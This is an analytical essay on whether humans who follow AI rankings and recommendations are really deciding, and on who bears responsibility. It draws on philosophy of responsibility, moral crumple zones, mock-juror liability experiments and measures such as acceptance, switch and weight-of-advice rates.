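A reviewer could choose all the values herself and still depend on the system for her facts. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, describes AI as a "plug" that replaces part of a person's reasoning. In her main example, you must decide whether to adopt an animal, which you will take home if it is a dog but not if it is a wolf. Your only information is an AI system's estimate, based on a photograph, of how likely it is to be a dog.

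Suppose a system that tells wolves from dogs has a high reported success rate. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and it uses the snow to recognize wolves, so it could mistake a wolf on grass for a dog. Nobody has imposed a value on you or taken away your power to refuse, but your decision can still go wrong because you had no way to know that the system relies on snow.

Babushkina concludes that people have a duty to evaluate an AI's output as a reason before acting on it. The rule "if it is a dog, I will adopt it" has to become "if this output is a good reason to believe it is a dog, I have a good reason to adopt it". If the output is not a good reason, the person does not yet know enough to choose, and should look for other evidence or accept that they are taking a moral risk. Being ready to take the blame afterward does not satisfy this duty, since a person can do that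 without having done anything to prevent the harm.

She goes too far in holding that even a correct belief based on such a system is largely a matter of luck because the system matches patterns and does not aim at truth. A pregnancy test does not aim at truth either, and most people who use one could not explain how it works, but they can still know from it whether they are pregnant if the test is reliable in conditions like theirs. The wolf detector has the more specific problem that its success rate came from pictures that all had the same giveaway, and the user had no way to find this out.

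Babushkina does not conclude that the AI makes the decision. She writes that AI is not like a gun to the head, because the person remains free and can seek more information. The final human choice therefore still matters in her account, though many working arrangements leave people too little time or information to make it properly.

### The person on the list

Walton, Zeiser and Babushkina all focus on the person using the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually does the same. Researchers ask whether the doctor, judge or recruiter still exercises sound judgment, but pay less attention to whether the people being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. By the time anyone exercises oversight, a system may already have turned need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score.

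Ji borrows the idea of "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, irreversible choices that a person makes knowing which other lives they are giving up. Someone who "drifts" ends up in a new life through small steps, without facing the choice. Ji worries that a ranking can make drifting look like opting. The person picks from a set of options, but the system has already shaped which futures seem realistic.

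Omar's case shows how this could happen. If β is 0.7, the company can tell him that he would have come first with a technical score above 0.80 instead of 0.65. He might spend two years on courses to reach that score. Researchers call such advice "recourse", and Ji criticizes it for usually starting after someone has set the target. Nobody tells Omar that he would have come first with his current skills if β had been 0.3. He may see the company's choice of weight as a fact about his own ability.

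The objection shows that a reviewer's freedom may do little for the person under review. If Omar were eleventh in a system that forwards only ten names, the reviewer would never see him, even if she were wise, unhurried and free to reject anyone on the screen. The objection does not show that the ranking is the decision, and it is not specific to AI, since it also applies to school exams and most job advertisements.

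### What "almost always followed" proves

The European Union's highest court treated some credit scores as decisions in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Suppose a recruiter accepts the first name in 98 of 100 searches. That rate alone doesn't show that the system likewise decides, because it only counts how often the recommendation matches the final choice, and three very different recruiters could have the same rate.

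| How the recruiter works | If the system had ordered the same candidates differently | If the first candidate had a forged degree |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every file before opening the list | Makes the same choice as before | Rejects the candidate |
| Opens the list and checks the first candidate for problems | Takes the new first name | Rejects the candidate |
| Clicks on the first name | Takes the new first name | Accepts the candidate |

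The first recruiter makes her own decision and happens to agree with the system. The second lets the ranking select a candidate and then checks the selection, roughly as Lange recommends. Only the third fits the claim that the ranking determines the choice. To tell them apart, we must know what each would have done in a situation that may never have come up.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) examined the first of these hypotheticals in a field experiment at a selective college. Admissions reviewers saw a score from one of two models, and which score they saw did not systematically sway their decisions. This counts against the view that people simply pass on whatever a model produces, at least in that setting. As the paper acknowledges, it does not show that the reviewers were checking the models properly, since people can also ignore a score for bad reasons.

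A thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggests that the power to refuse does not settle who decides. In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), he imagined a man named Black who wants Jones to perform a certain act and is ready to interfere if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black played no part in what he did.

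Critics such as David Widerker and Robert Kane asked how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, Jones was arguably never free, but if nothing guarantees it, he could still have decided differently. A simpler case avoids this dispute. Suppose a recruiter reads all five files and picks Lee on the merits, unaware that a software fault would have changed any other choice to Lee. She had no control over who got the job, but she still made a choice of her own. A recruiter with a working override button who clicks on the first name without reading has control but doesn't use it. The power to change the result is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having made a real choice, and how the person came to choose matters more.

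A power can be real even if it is never used. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may not touch it for a whole lesson because the student drives well. She is supervising if she is watching the road and would brake in an emergency, but not if she is asleep, even though she has the same pedal and the same record of never using it. Even when she is awake, though, the student steers. Likewise, a reviewer who would catch serious errors may share responsibility for the result without having selected the candidate.

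A high acceptance rate may also reflect the reviewer's own earlier decision. If a manager thinks hard about the job, sets β at 0.7 and checks that the scores are sound, she might accept the first name every time because the list applies her own criteria, and the decision would still be hers.

To conclude that a system decides because a person almost always follows its rankings, we must also show that her choice would have changed if the order had, that she would have missed a clear error, and that the criteria were not her own. Even then, we would have shown only that she did not decide. The people who set the weights may have decided, or nobody may have.

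In some workplaces, people can depart from the AI's ranking and clearly do. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters first see a list of candidates recommended by AI, but they can skip it and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. In data covering 58,765 jobs, the lists that recruiters put together by hand were fairer to men and women than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, often according to how hard a job seemed to fill, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Even so, being able to search lets recruiters find a candidate ranked eleventh, which a power to veto names on a list of ten would not.

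### Human advisers, checklists and guidelines

People have always relied on choices made by someone else. A headhunter who sends a company three names has rejected everyone else. Medical guidelines contain judgments about which side effects are worth accepting, and a checklist sets what a pilot looks at first. If every such judgment turned a recommendation into a decision, hardly anyone who took advice would count as deciding anything. Critics of the distinction must therefore either accept this conclusion or explain how AI is different.

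Walton partly agrees. He says that a simple statistical formula can contain an unexamined value just as a modern AI model can, and that bureaucracies had the same problem long before computers. In his view, AI makes unexamined criteria easier to spread and harder to notice, because fluent output looks finished. He also distinguishes adopting a standard from buying one. Doctors follow guidelines that their profession has debated, continues to revise, and will defend, whereas a company that buys a hiring tool may also be buying a definition of merit that nobody has defended.

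Everyone has to rely on scientific studies and other people's testimony, which can also contain value judgments. Zeiser argues that machine-learning systems differ because building one involves many such judgments, and developers often make them by intuition instead of following a method that others could inspect. Babushkina compares AI with habits and social scripts, which a person can in principle notice and revise. She thinks AI is unusual because it takes over parts of reasoning in new ways and may leave people less able to do that reasoning themselves.

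Ji argues that teachers, families and markets all influence what people want from life, but they do it slowly and often disagree, which leaves room for second thoughts. An AI system can combine these influences into one confident path before the person has had time to test it, which Ji calls "algorithmic compression".

The number of organizations using the same system may matter most. If fifty companies each chose their own β, some would probably set it below one third, and Omar would come first there. If all fifty bought the same software with β fixed at 0.7, he would come fourth at every one. A single headhunter with strange preferences could not lower his rank at all fifty. AI differs from most human advisers in this way, but the difference is one of scale, and a national exam with fixed weights would have a similar effect.

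A ranking system can be easier to challenge than a human adviser in one respect. A company can show the reviewer β, then rerun the ranking with β set to 0.4 to see which candidates move. It cannot do this with a headhunter, who may not know how much weight she gives to a firm handshake.

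## Who is responsible when a person follows an AI's advice

When a doctor follows an AI's recommendation and the patient is harmed, the doctor may feel responsible, other people may blame her, and she may actually be responsible. Any of these can be true without the others. A conscientious doctor may feel guilty about a harm that nobody could have foreseen. A careless doctor may feel no guilt, and may escape blame because nobody finds out what she did. A newspaper may blame a doctor whose hospital gave her a faulty system and ten seconds to check it.

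These differences matter for the view that AI advice can misplace responsibility more than full automation does. In version D of the treatment example, no doctor approves the drug, so anyone who wants an explanation has to ask the hospital or the software company. In version B, the patient may get the same drug from the same system, but a doctor has confirmed it and her name is on the order. If people blame only her, those who had more influence over the result escape blame.

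### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system that she had little power to control. Elish compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation. Elish notes that this can happen without anyone planning it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then jammed open and let cooling water drain out. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water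 and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the gauge, and the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Early news coverage attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organization but still concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

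Elish's more recent example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was a moral crumple zone only if she received more blame than her control and knowledge justified. The different legal outcomes don't prove that she did, since she may have failed to watch the road.

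These cases are closer to version C, where the system proceeds unless someone stops it, than to a ranked list. Elish chose them as illustrations, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how often.

### Fairness to clinicians

Smith, Birchley and Ives apply Elish's idea to medicine in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which read a cancer patient's record and gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments. An IBM consultant said that Watson "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". Smith and colleagues object that this lets a company sell a system for its superior judgment while leaving the doctor to answer for its errors.

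Their argument starts from the premise that it is unfair to hold someone solely responsible for missing an error she could not reasonably have detected. Hospitals buy these systems because they can draw conclusions doctors can't. If a system also cannot explain its reasoning, the doctor has no reliable way to tell a correct recommendation from a mistaken one. Telling her to double-check the output doesn't help, and she is at fault whether she follows bad advice or rejects good advice.

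They then argue that the company shares the responsibility. They use an account on which a person or company is responsible for a result if it acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the result. A company sells medical AI voluntarily. It may be unable to predict a particular error, but it can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that some doctors will accept the wrong answer. The doctor may have had less choice, because her hospital may have bought the system on the advice of a national health body and her insurer may expect her to use it.

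A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows how such an error can arise. In its data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so the model predicted a lower risk of death for them. Nobody used it on patients, but a hurried doctor who trusted it might have sent home someone who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the company responsible. But this doctor could have caught the error, because she should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The argument from unfairness is stronger when a doctor has no knowledge of her own to check the output against.

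It also relies on treating every bad result as a fault. In the treatment example, 38 of every 100 patients get a drug that is not the best one for them even if the doctor always follows the system, but 75 do if she always chooses the second drug. Following the system is therefore the reasonable policy, and the 38 disappointing results are not faults. The doctor faces a no-win choice only if patients, employers or courts judge her by the result rather than by how she made the decision.

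Smith and colleagues want doctors, hospitals and companies to share both the responsibility and the costs. Doctors would still answer for reckless decisions and for following advice that was obviously dangerous. One objection is that it hardly matters who is responsible, because the hospital usually pays the compensation. Smith and colleagues reply that a lawsuit can damage a doctor's life and career even if someone else pays, and that a company has less reason to fix its product when it doesn't pay for errors.

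### Questions that blame does not settle

Sharing the blame fairly would not solve every problem with AI advice. Zeiser distinguishes three questions that people often run together:

- Who deserves blame or punishment (accountability)?
- Whose values does the decision express (attributability)?
- Who can explain and justify the decision (answerability)?

The person who deserves blame for a decision, the person who accepts the blame and the person who can explain the decision can be different people. A manager may accept the blame for an employee's decision that she had no part in. A recruiter who relied carelessly on an opaque AI ranking may deserve blame, yet be unable to tell a rejected applicant what counted against him.

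Zeiser mentions "blank check responsibility", an arrangement that would settle only who takes the blame. If the hospital's director signed a promise to take the blame for whatever version B recommends, a harmed patient would know whom to complain to. But the director might not know why the system preferred one drug to another, or whether anyone had weighed the drug's side effects as the patient would have.

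Zeiser leaves open how much this matters, and it depends on the decision. Someone with a simple infection may want only a drug that works, and compensation if it doesn't. If a judge denies a defendant bail, the defendant has a much stronger claim to an explanation.

### The case that no responsibility gap need arise

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann use a classical account of responsibility to argue that a responsibility gap is not inevitable. On this account, a person is responsible for a result if she meets the knowledge condition, helped to cause the result, and was able to weigh the options and decide for herself. Matthias and Sparrow would add that she must still be able to control events after setting them in motion.

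Besides the driver with epilepsy, Lauwaert and Oimann use the example of an officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Few people would hold the child responsible, but most would probably blame the officer. He could not control what the child did in battle, but he knew what might happen and took the risk.

If the officer is responsible for the killing despite having no control over it, a doctor who can still reject each recommendation seems to have even less of an excuse. This supports replying to Smith and colleagues that a professional who chooses to rely on a tool is responsible for that choice. They consider a version of this reply, in which a doctor is in charge because her job is to collect advice, find the errors in it and make a judgment. Similarly, a pilot who trusts a gauge she knows to be faulty cannot blame the gauge for the crash.

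The reply works only if the doctor chose to rely on the system and knew enough about the risk. If nobody had diagnosed the driver's epilepsy, he would not be responsible for the cyclist's injury. A doctor is in a similar position if the company never told her that its system performs badly on patients with asthma. And if the hospital requires its doctors to use the system, the hospital made much of the choice. The principle behind the reply therefore often makes managers and companies responsible instead of the doctor.

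Lauwaert and Oimann's argument is also compatible with Elish's. They point out that one responsible person is enough to close a responsibility gap, while Elish worries that people may blame the wrong person, or blame one of several too much. At Three Mile Island, plenty of people met the conditions for responsibility.

They add that a gap would not always be a moral disaster. Blame helps to prevent future harm, but a programmer can often correct a system without anyone being punished. Punishment can also affirm the victim's worth, but so can a funeral. The point about correction is plausible when someone is eager to fix the fault, but less reassuring when the fix is expensive and the company pays nothing for leaving the fault in place.

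### Who feels responsible

In the drone experiment described earlier, Faas and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for the final crash. Participants felt less responsible only if the AI had left them a single action to select.

No action could have prevented that crash, yet participants with six selectable actions felt more responsible for it than those with one. They didn't know that every action would fail, and they had at least made a choice. Still, the result shows that people can feel responsible for a harm they could not have prevented.

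People felt less responsible but did not assign more responsibility to the developer. It is less clear whether they assigned more to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible people rated the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six selectable actions.

Cutting the list from six actions to two did not detectably improve or speed up decisions. In this task, the company gained a measurable benefit from the AI only when the person was left with no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether rules should require human oversight when the person neither improves the result nor has enough choice to be responsible for it.

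The participants were not drone professionals, and no real drone was at risk. Doctors have professional duties that might make them feel responsible even in version B. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". Others were unsure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable. They were describing whom they expect people to blame, which may differ from how responsible they would feel and from what a court would decide.

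### Whom observers blame

Other experiments ask people to judge someone else's decision. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments, each with about 200 people, that used real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The COMPAS risk tool had scored these defendants from 1 to 10, and the researchers turned scores of 1 to 5 into "grant bail" and higher scores into "deny bail". In one experiment, an AI or a human judge advised another judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, an AI or a human judge decided alone. Each participant read eight cases and rated the adviser or decider on several kinds of responsibility.

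Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, whether the role was to advise or to decide. They also rated the two similarly on causing the result and owing compensation. However, participants assigned blame and a duty to compensate less than other kinds of responsibility, so the similarity does not mean that they blamed the AI heavily. They were more willing to say that humans had the task, authority and skills to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes than to say the same of the AI.

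The experiments leave out the person who follows the advice, who matters most for the crumple-zone argument. In the advice experiment, that person was the judge, but participants rated the adviser instead. The results therefore don't show whether an AI adviser reduces the judge's blame or is just blamed as well.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) asked about both sides. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or didn't. A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device in the crash stories. Participants rated responsibility on a 200-point scale. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the assistant was active instead of inactive.

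| Story | Change in driver's rating | Change in assistant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, AI assistant | −28 | +47 |
| No crash, AI assistant | −43 | +137 |
| Crash, ordinary device | −17 | −14 |

Longin and colleagues found that neither change for the ordinary device was statistically significant in their main analysis. They conclude that people divide responsibility between a driver and an AI, but not between a driver and a simpler tool. Their evidence is strong for the assistant's rating, which rose only when the device was an AI. It is weaker for the driver's rating, because an active AI lowered that rating by 28 points, compared with 17 for the ordinary device, and the follow-up study was much smaller.

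Even when the AI assistant was active and the car crashed, the driver's rating was 68 points higher than the assistant's. When the driver avoided the crash, the two ratings were about equal. People were more willing to give the AI credit for a success than blame for a failure. That pattern would suit a company that wants praise when its product succeeds and wants users held responsible when it fails.

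Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, studied how blame changes as an AI takes over more of the work. They gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a legal recommendation that turned out to be inappropriate because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In each story, a human reviewer had the final say. Participants then rated the reviewer's responsibility, the AI's responsibility and the reviewer's control from 1 to 7.

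| AI's role in the story | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and organizes documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommends, and the reviewer can inspect the evidence and revise | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Does most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checks for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

The reviewer's responsibility rating fell by 1.69 points as her control fell by 1.75, which suggests that people don't always treat the nearest human as a moral crumple zone, someone who keeps the blame despite having little control. This doesn't prove that 3.87 is a fair rating, because we have no standard for how many points of blame a given amount of control deserves. The experiment also can't show which change mattered, because the stories varied the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene together.

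Participants knew from the stories exactly what the reviewer and the AI had each done. But newspaper readers in 1979 did not at first know which gauges the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. People may treat operators more fairly when they know what the operators could see and do. If so, careful records of how a decision was made would protect people who had little control.

These ratings show whom people blame, but whether someone deserves blame depends on what that person knew and controlled. Longin and colleagues' participants held the AI partly responsible while also describing it as a tool. If a tool cannot deserve blame, the participants were either mistaken or using "responsible" in a weaker sense, such as having helped to cause the result.

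### What mock jurors think of doctors

If a jury finds a doctor negligent, she is normally legally liable, even if she did nothing morally wrong. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors in the United States would judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. They recruited about 2,000 adults and analyzed the answers of 1,356, excluding the others mostly for failing comprehension checks.

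Each participant read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

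Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults. They also extended it to 248 doctors and 1,358 other adults in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the court. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
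|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting. But a doctor who rejected the advice also gave a different dose, so jurors may have been judging the dose as well as the choice to accept or reject the advice.

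Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI's advice. In 2020, US adults rated each dose, standard or unusual, 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when it had advised against it. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses. Following the AI thus gave doctors some protection whichever dose it recommended, though much less in the later study. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited people through different online panels.

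The German results are less consistent. When a doctor gave the unusual dose, the AI's support clearly improved other doctors' view of that doctor but made little difference to the public's view. When a doctor gave the standard dose, the AI's support improved the public's view, but the difference among doctors was too small to distinguish from chance.

These findings complicate the fear that a doctor will take the blame for an AI's mistakes. In the stories where the doctor accepted the AI's advice, it was wrong, yet jurors treated it as a partial excuse. They judged her more harshly when she gave the same dose against the AI's advice. As Tobia and colleagues point out, their experiment did not test whether a doctor would have been better off without an AI.

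Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of radiologists' liability with more than 1,300 participants. Michael Bernstein, who led it, warned that missing an abnormality that an AI had caught could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants judged radiologists less harshly when told how often the AI made mistakes, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* That seems right, because if only 5 of every 100 scans that the AI flags contain a real problem, a radiologist has good reason to disagree with most of its warnings.

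*How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes the same team's next study, which tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked at it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the one who looked twice.

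The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. But looking twice is evidence of greater care, so the difference in blame may partly reflect a real difference in responsibility. This difference in blame may also give hospitals a reason to add a second reading mainly for legal protection, even though doing so did not help the patient in this story.

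Grayson Baird, another member of the team, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with an AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. This caution leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. The doctor still has the formal power to reject the recommendation, but if she expects a jury to punish her for doing so, she has a reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong.

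## How a ranked list steers a choice, and how to measure it

A doctor may follow an AI's recommendation because she fears a lawsuit, because she trusts the AI, or because she had already reached the same conclusion. All three cases count equally toward her acceptance rate. To measure how much the AI influenced her, we need to know what she would have chosen with no recommendation or with a different one.

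### Position in the list

A ranking influences choices partly by directing attention. Researchers who study search engines describe this with the position-based model, which *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) states as a product of two probabilities:

chance of choosing an item = chance of examining its rank × chance of judging it suitable

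Suppose a recruiter always reads the file of the first candidate on a list but reads the third candidate's file only half the time. Nadia, one of the five engineers in the hiring example, has a 60 percent chance of being shortlisted if the recruiter reads her file. Her overall chance is therefore 60 percent when the system ranks her first and 30 percent when it ranks her third. The company's choice of the weight β determines which of those two places she gets, and the recruiter's opinion of her is the same in both cases.

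Researchers can estimate how likely people are to examine each rank by moving the same item between ranks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, did this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles. Before showing a list, the software swapped the top article with one at a random rank among the first 21. An article is equally suitable at any rank, so on this model any drop in its clicks comes from its rank. The estimated chance of examination fell to about 12 percent of the top rank's.

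The model assumes that position affects only what people look at, but an earlier experiment casts doubt on this. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of students using Google. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped these two results. Even when independent judges rated the second result on the swapped page more relevant, students clicked only the first result in 10 cases and only the second in 7. A high rank therefore seems to have made a result look better, although the swapped group had usable eye-tracking data for only five students.

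In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski report a similar experiment, which they ran with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Position again influenced where the students looked, but their clicks depended on relevance. When the researchers reversed the whole list, the students could correct for the bad ranking, but they spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the page, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal order.

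These small studies provide stronger evidence that order affects attention than that it affects judgment. If order works mainly through attention, it should matter less in version A of the treatment example, where the doctor sees all three drugs at once, than in a list of 100 job candidates.

A list may also influence which people a user chooses from outside it. Kaya and Bogers report that when Jobindex recruiters searched by hand after looking through the AI's suggestions, they contacted women at 88 percent of the rate for men, compared with 81 percent when they had skipped the suggestions. The study could not establish whether the list caused this difference, but if it did, an acceptance rate would not measure the effect.

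### Automation bias, anchoring and defaults

Even a single recommendation can influence a choice. One reason is automation bias. A doctor shows this bias if she approves a recommended drug even though the chart in front of her lists the patient's allergy to it. Following a wrong recommendation does not by itself show automation bias, because she may have had no evidence that it was wrong.

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgment to shift toward a number or answer she saw before forming her own. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk at 40 percent might settle on 55 after seeing a machine's score of 70. This can happen without her trusting the machine, because even an arbitrary number can act as an anchor.

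Asking people to form their own view before they see a recommendation should reduce anchoring, but it does not always improve decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. The only one that compared the two orders found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. An anchor can help if it is usually close to the truth. Another study in the review found that clinicians agreed more often with recommendations worded as instructions than with neutral descriptions.

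A default is what happens if a person does nothing. People may keep it because changing it takes effort, or because they see it as official advice. A default can also raise the acceptance rate without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a doctor overlooks 10 of every 100 prompts and agrees with 80 of the 90 she reads. The acceptance rate is 80 percent in version B, where she must confirm, and 90 percent in version C, where not responding counts as accepting.

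### What the rates measure

Four rates describe how people respond to recommendations:

- The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that match the final decision, whatever the reason for the match.
- The override rate is the share of recommendations from which the final decision departs, so it equals 100 percent minus the acceptance rate.
- The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.
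- The rate of following wrong advice is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that match the final decision.

Published figures are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines the "switch fraction" as the share of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. This makes more sense for measuring influence because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, researchers can't infer reliance when the person's first answer already matched the advice.

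When the choice is a quantity, such as a drug dose, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. A doctor who first chose 10 milligrams, saw a recommendation of 20 and settled on 14 has moved 40 percent of the way to the recommendation.

### One acceptance rate, three explanations

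Suppose each case has two options, one of them right. The AI picks the right one in 90 percent of cases, a person working alone picks it in 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 (0.9 × 0.8 × 100) and both are wrong in 2, so they agree in 74 before the person sees the AI's answer. The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and the person in the other 8.

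Now suppose she sees each recommendation before making her final decision, and the acceptance rate is 95 percent. If she always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it, she switched to the AI's recommendation in 21 of the 26 disagreements, a switch rate of about 81 percent.

If she is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong, she ends up right in about 88 cases: the 72 in which both were right from the start, 81 percent of the 18 in which only the AI was, and 19 percent of the 8 in which only she was. She fails to catch about 8.5 of the AI's 10 errors, 2 because she made the same mistake and about 6.5 because she gives up a correct answer. She does better than she would alone, but she would have been right in 90 cases if she had accepted every recommendation.

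The same acceptance rate could arise without any influence. If an AI and a person are each right in 97.5 percent of cases and their mistakes are independent, they agree in about 95 percent of cases before the person sees the AI's answer. A system trained on a person's past decisions might also agree with her in 95 percent of cases because it repeats her mistakes. The table compares the three situations, assuming in the last two that the person never changes her answer.

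| Situation | Agreement before advice | Switch rate | Final accuracy | AI errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 90%, person in 80%, independent mistakes | 74% | 81% | 88% | 85% |
| Both right in 97.5%, independent mistakes | 95% | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Both right in 80%, mostly the same mistakes | 95% | 0% | 80% | 87.5% |

In the last situation, she lets most of the AI's errors through even though its advice never changes her mind. A high rate of following wrong advice therefore does not prove automation bias either, though it does show that the human check catches few errors, which may matter most to a patient.

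The switch rate also doesn't measure whether a person switches in the right cases. In the first situation, her final accuracy would be 95 percent if her 21 switches included all 18 disagreements in which the AI was right, but 85 percent if they included all 8 in which it was wrong.

For this reason, Guo and colleagues distinguish between the loss caused by relying on an AI too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Suppose the case files contain enough information to settle every disagreement. An ideal decision-maker would switch only 18 times and be right in 98 of 100 cases. Anyone who switches 21 times can be right in at most 95, and the person in the example gets about 7 more wrong by switching in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI less would address the smaller problem. If the files instead contain nothing that could settle a disagreement,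 her best policy is always to follow the AI, and she relies on it too little.

### Designs that reveal dependence

The simplest way to find out what someone would have chosen without the advice is to record her opinion before she sees it. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments did this. But a person who has already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than she would at work, where the recommendation is often on the screen from the start. Researchers can test for this by showing some participants the advice first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on predicting rearrest that compared the two approaches.

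Researchers can also give people different advice about the same case, ideally at random. If their decisions then differ, the advice caused the difference. This method doesn't require anyone to state an opinion before seeing the advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) varied the racial bias of an AI's hiring recommendations. The 528 participants saw five résumés at a time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). They chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored about 90 percent of the time.

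The comparison with neutral AI shows that people would have picked the favored group about half the time anyway, so roughly 40 of the 90 percentage points came from the biased advice. Wilson and colleagues found that the AI could sway even people who considered its recommendations poor, so asking participants what they thought of it would not have revealed this effect. In the college admissions experiment, by contrast, changing the score that reviewers saw did not systematically sway them.

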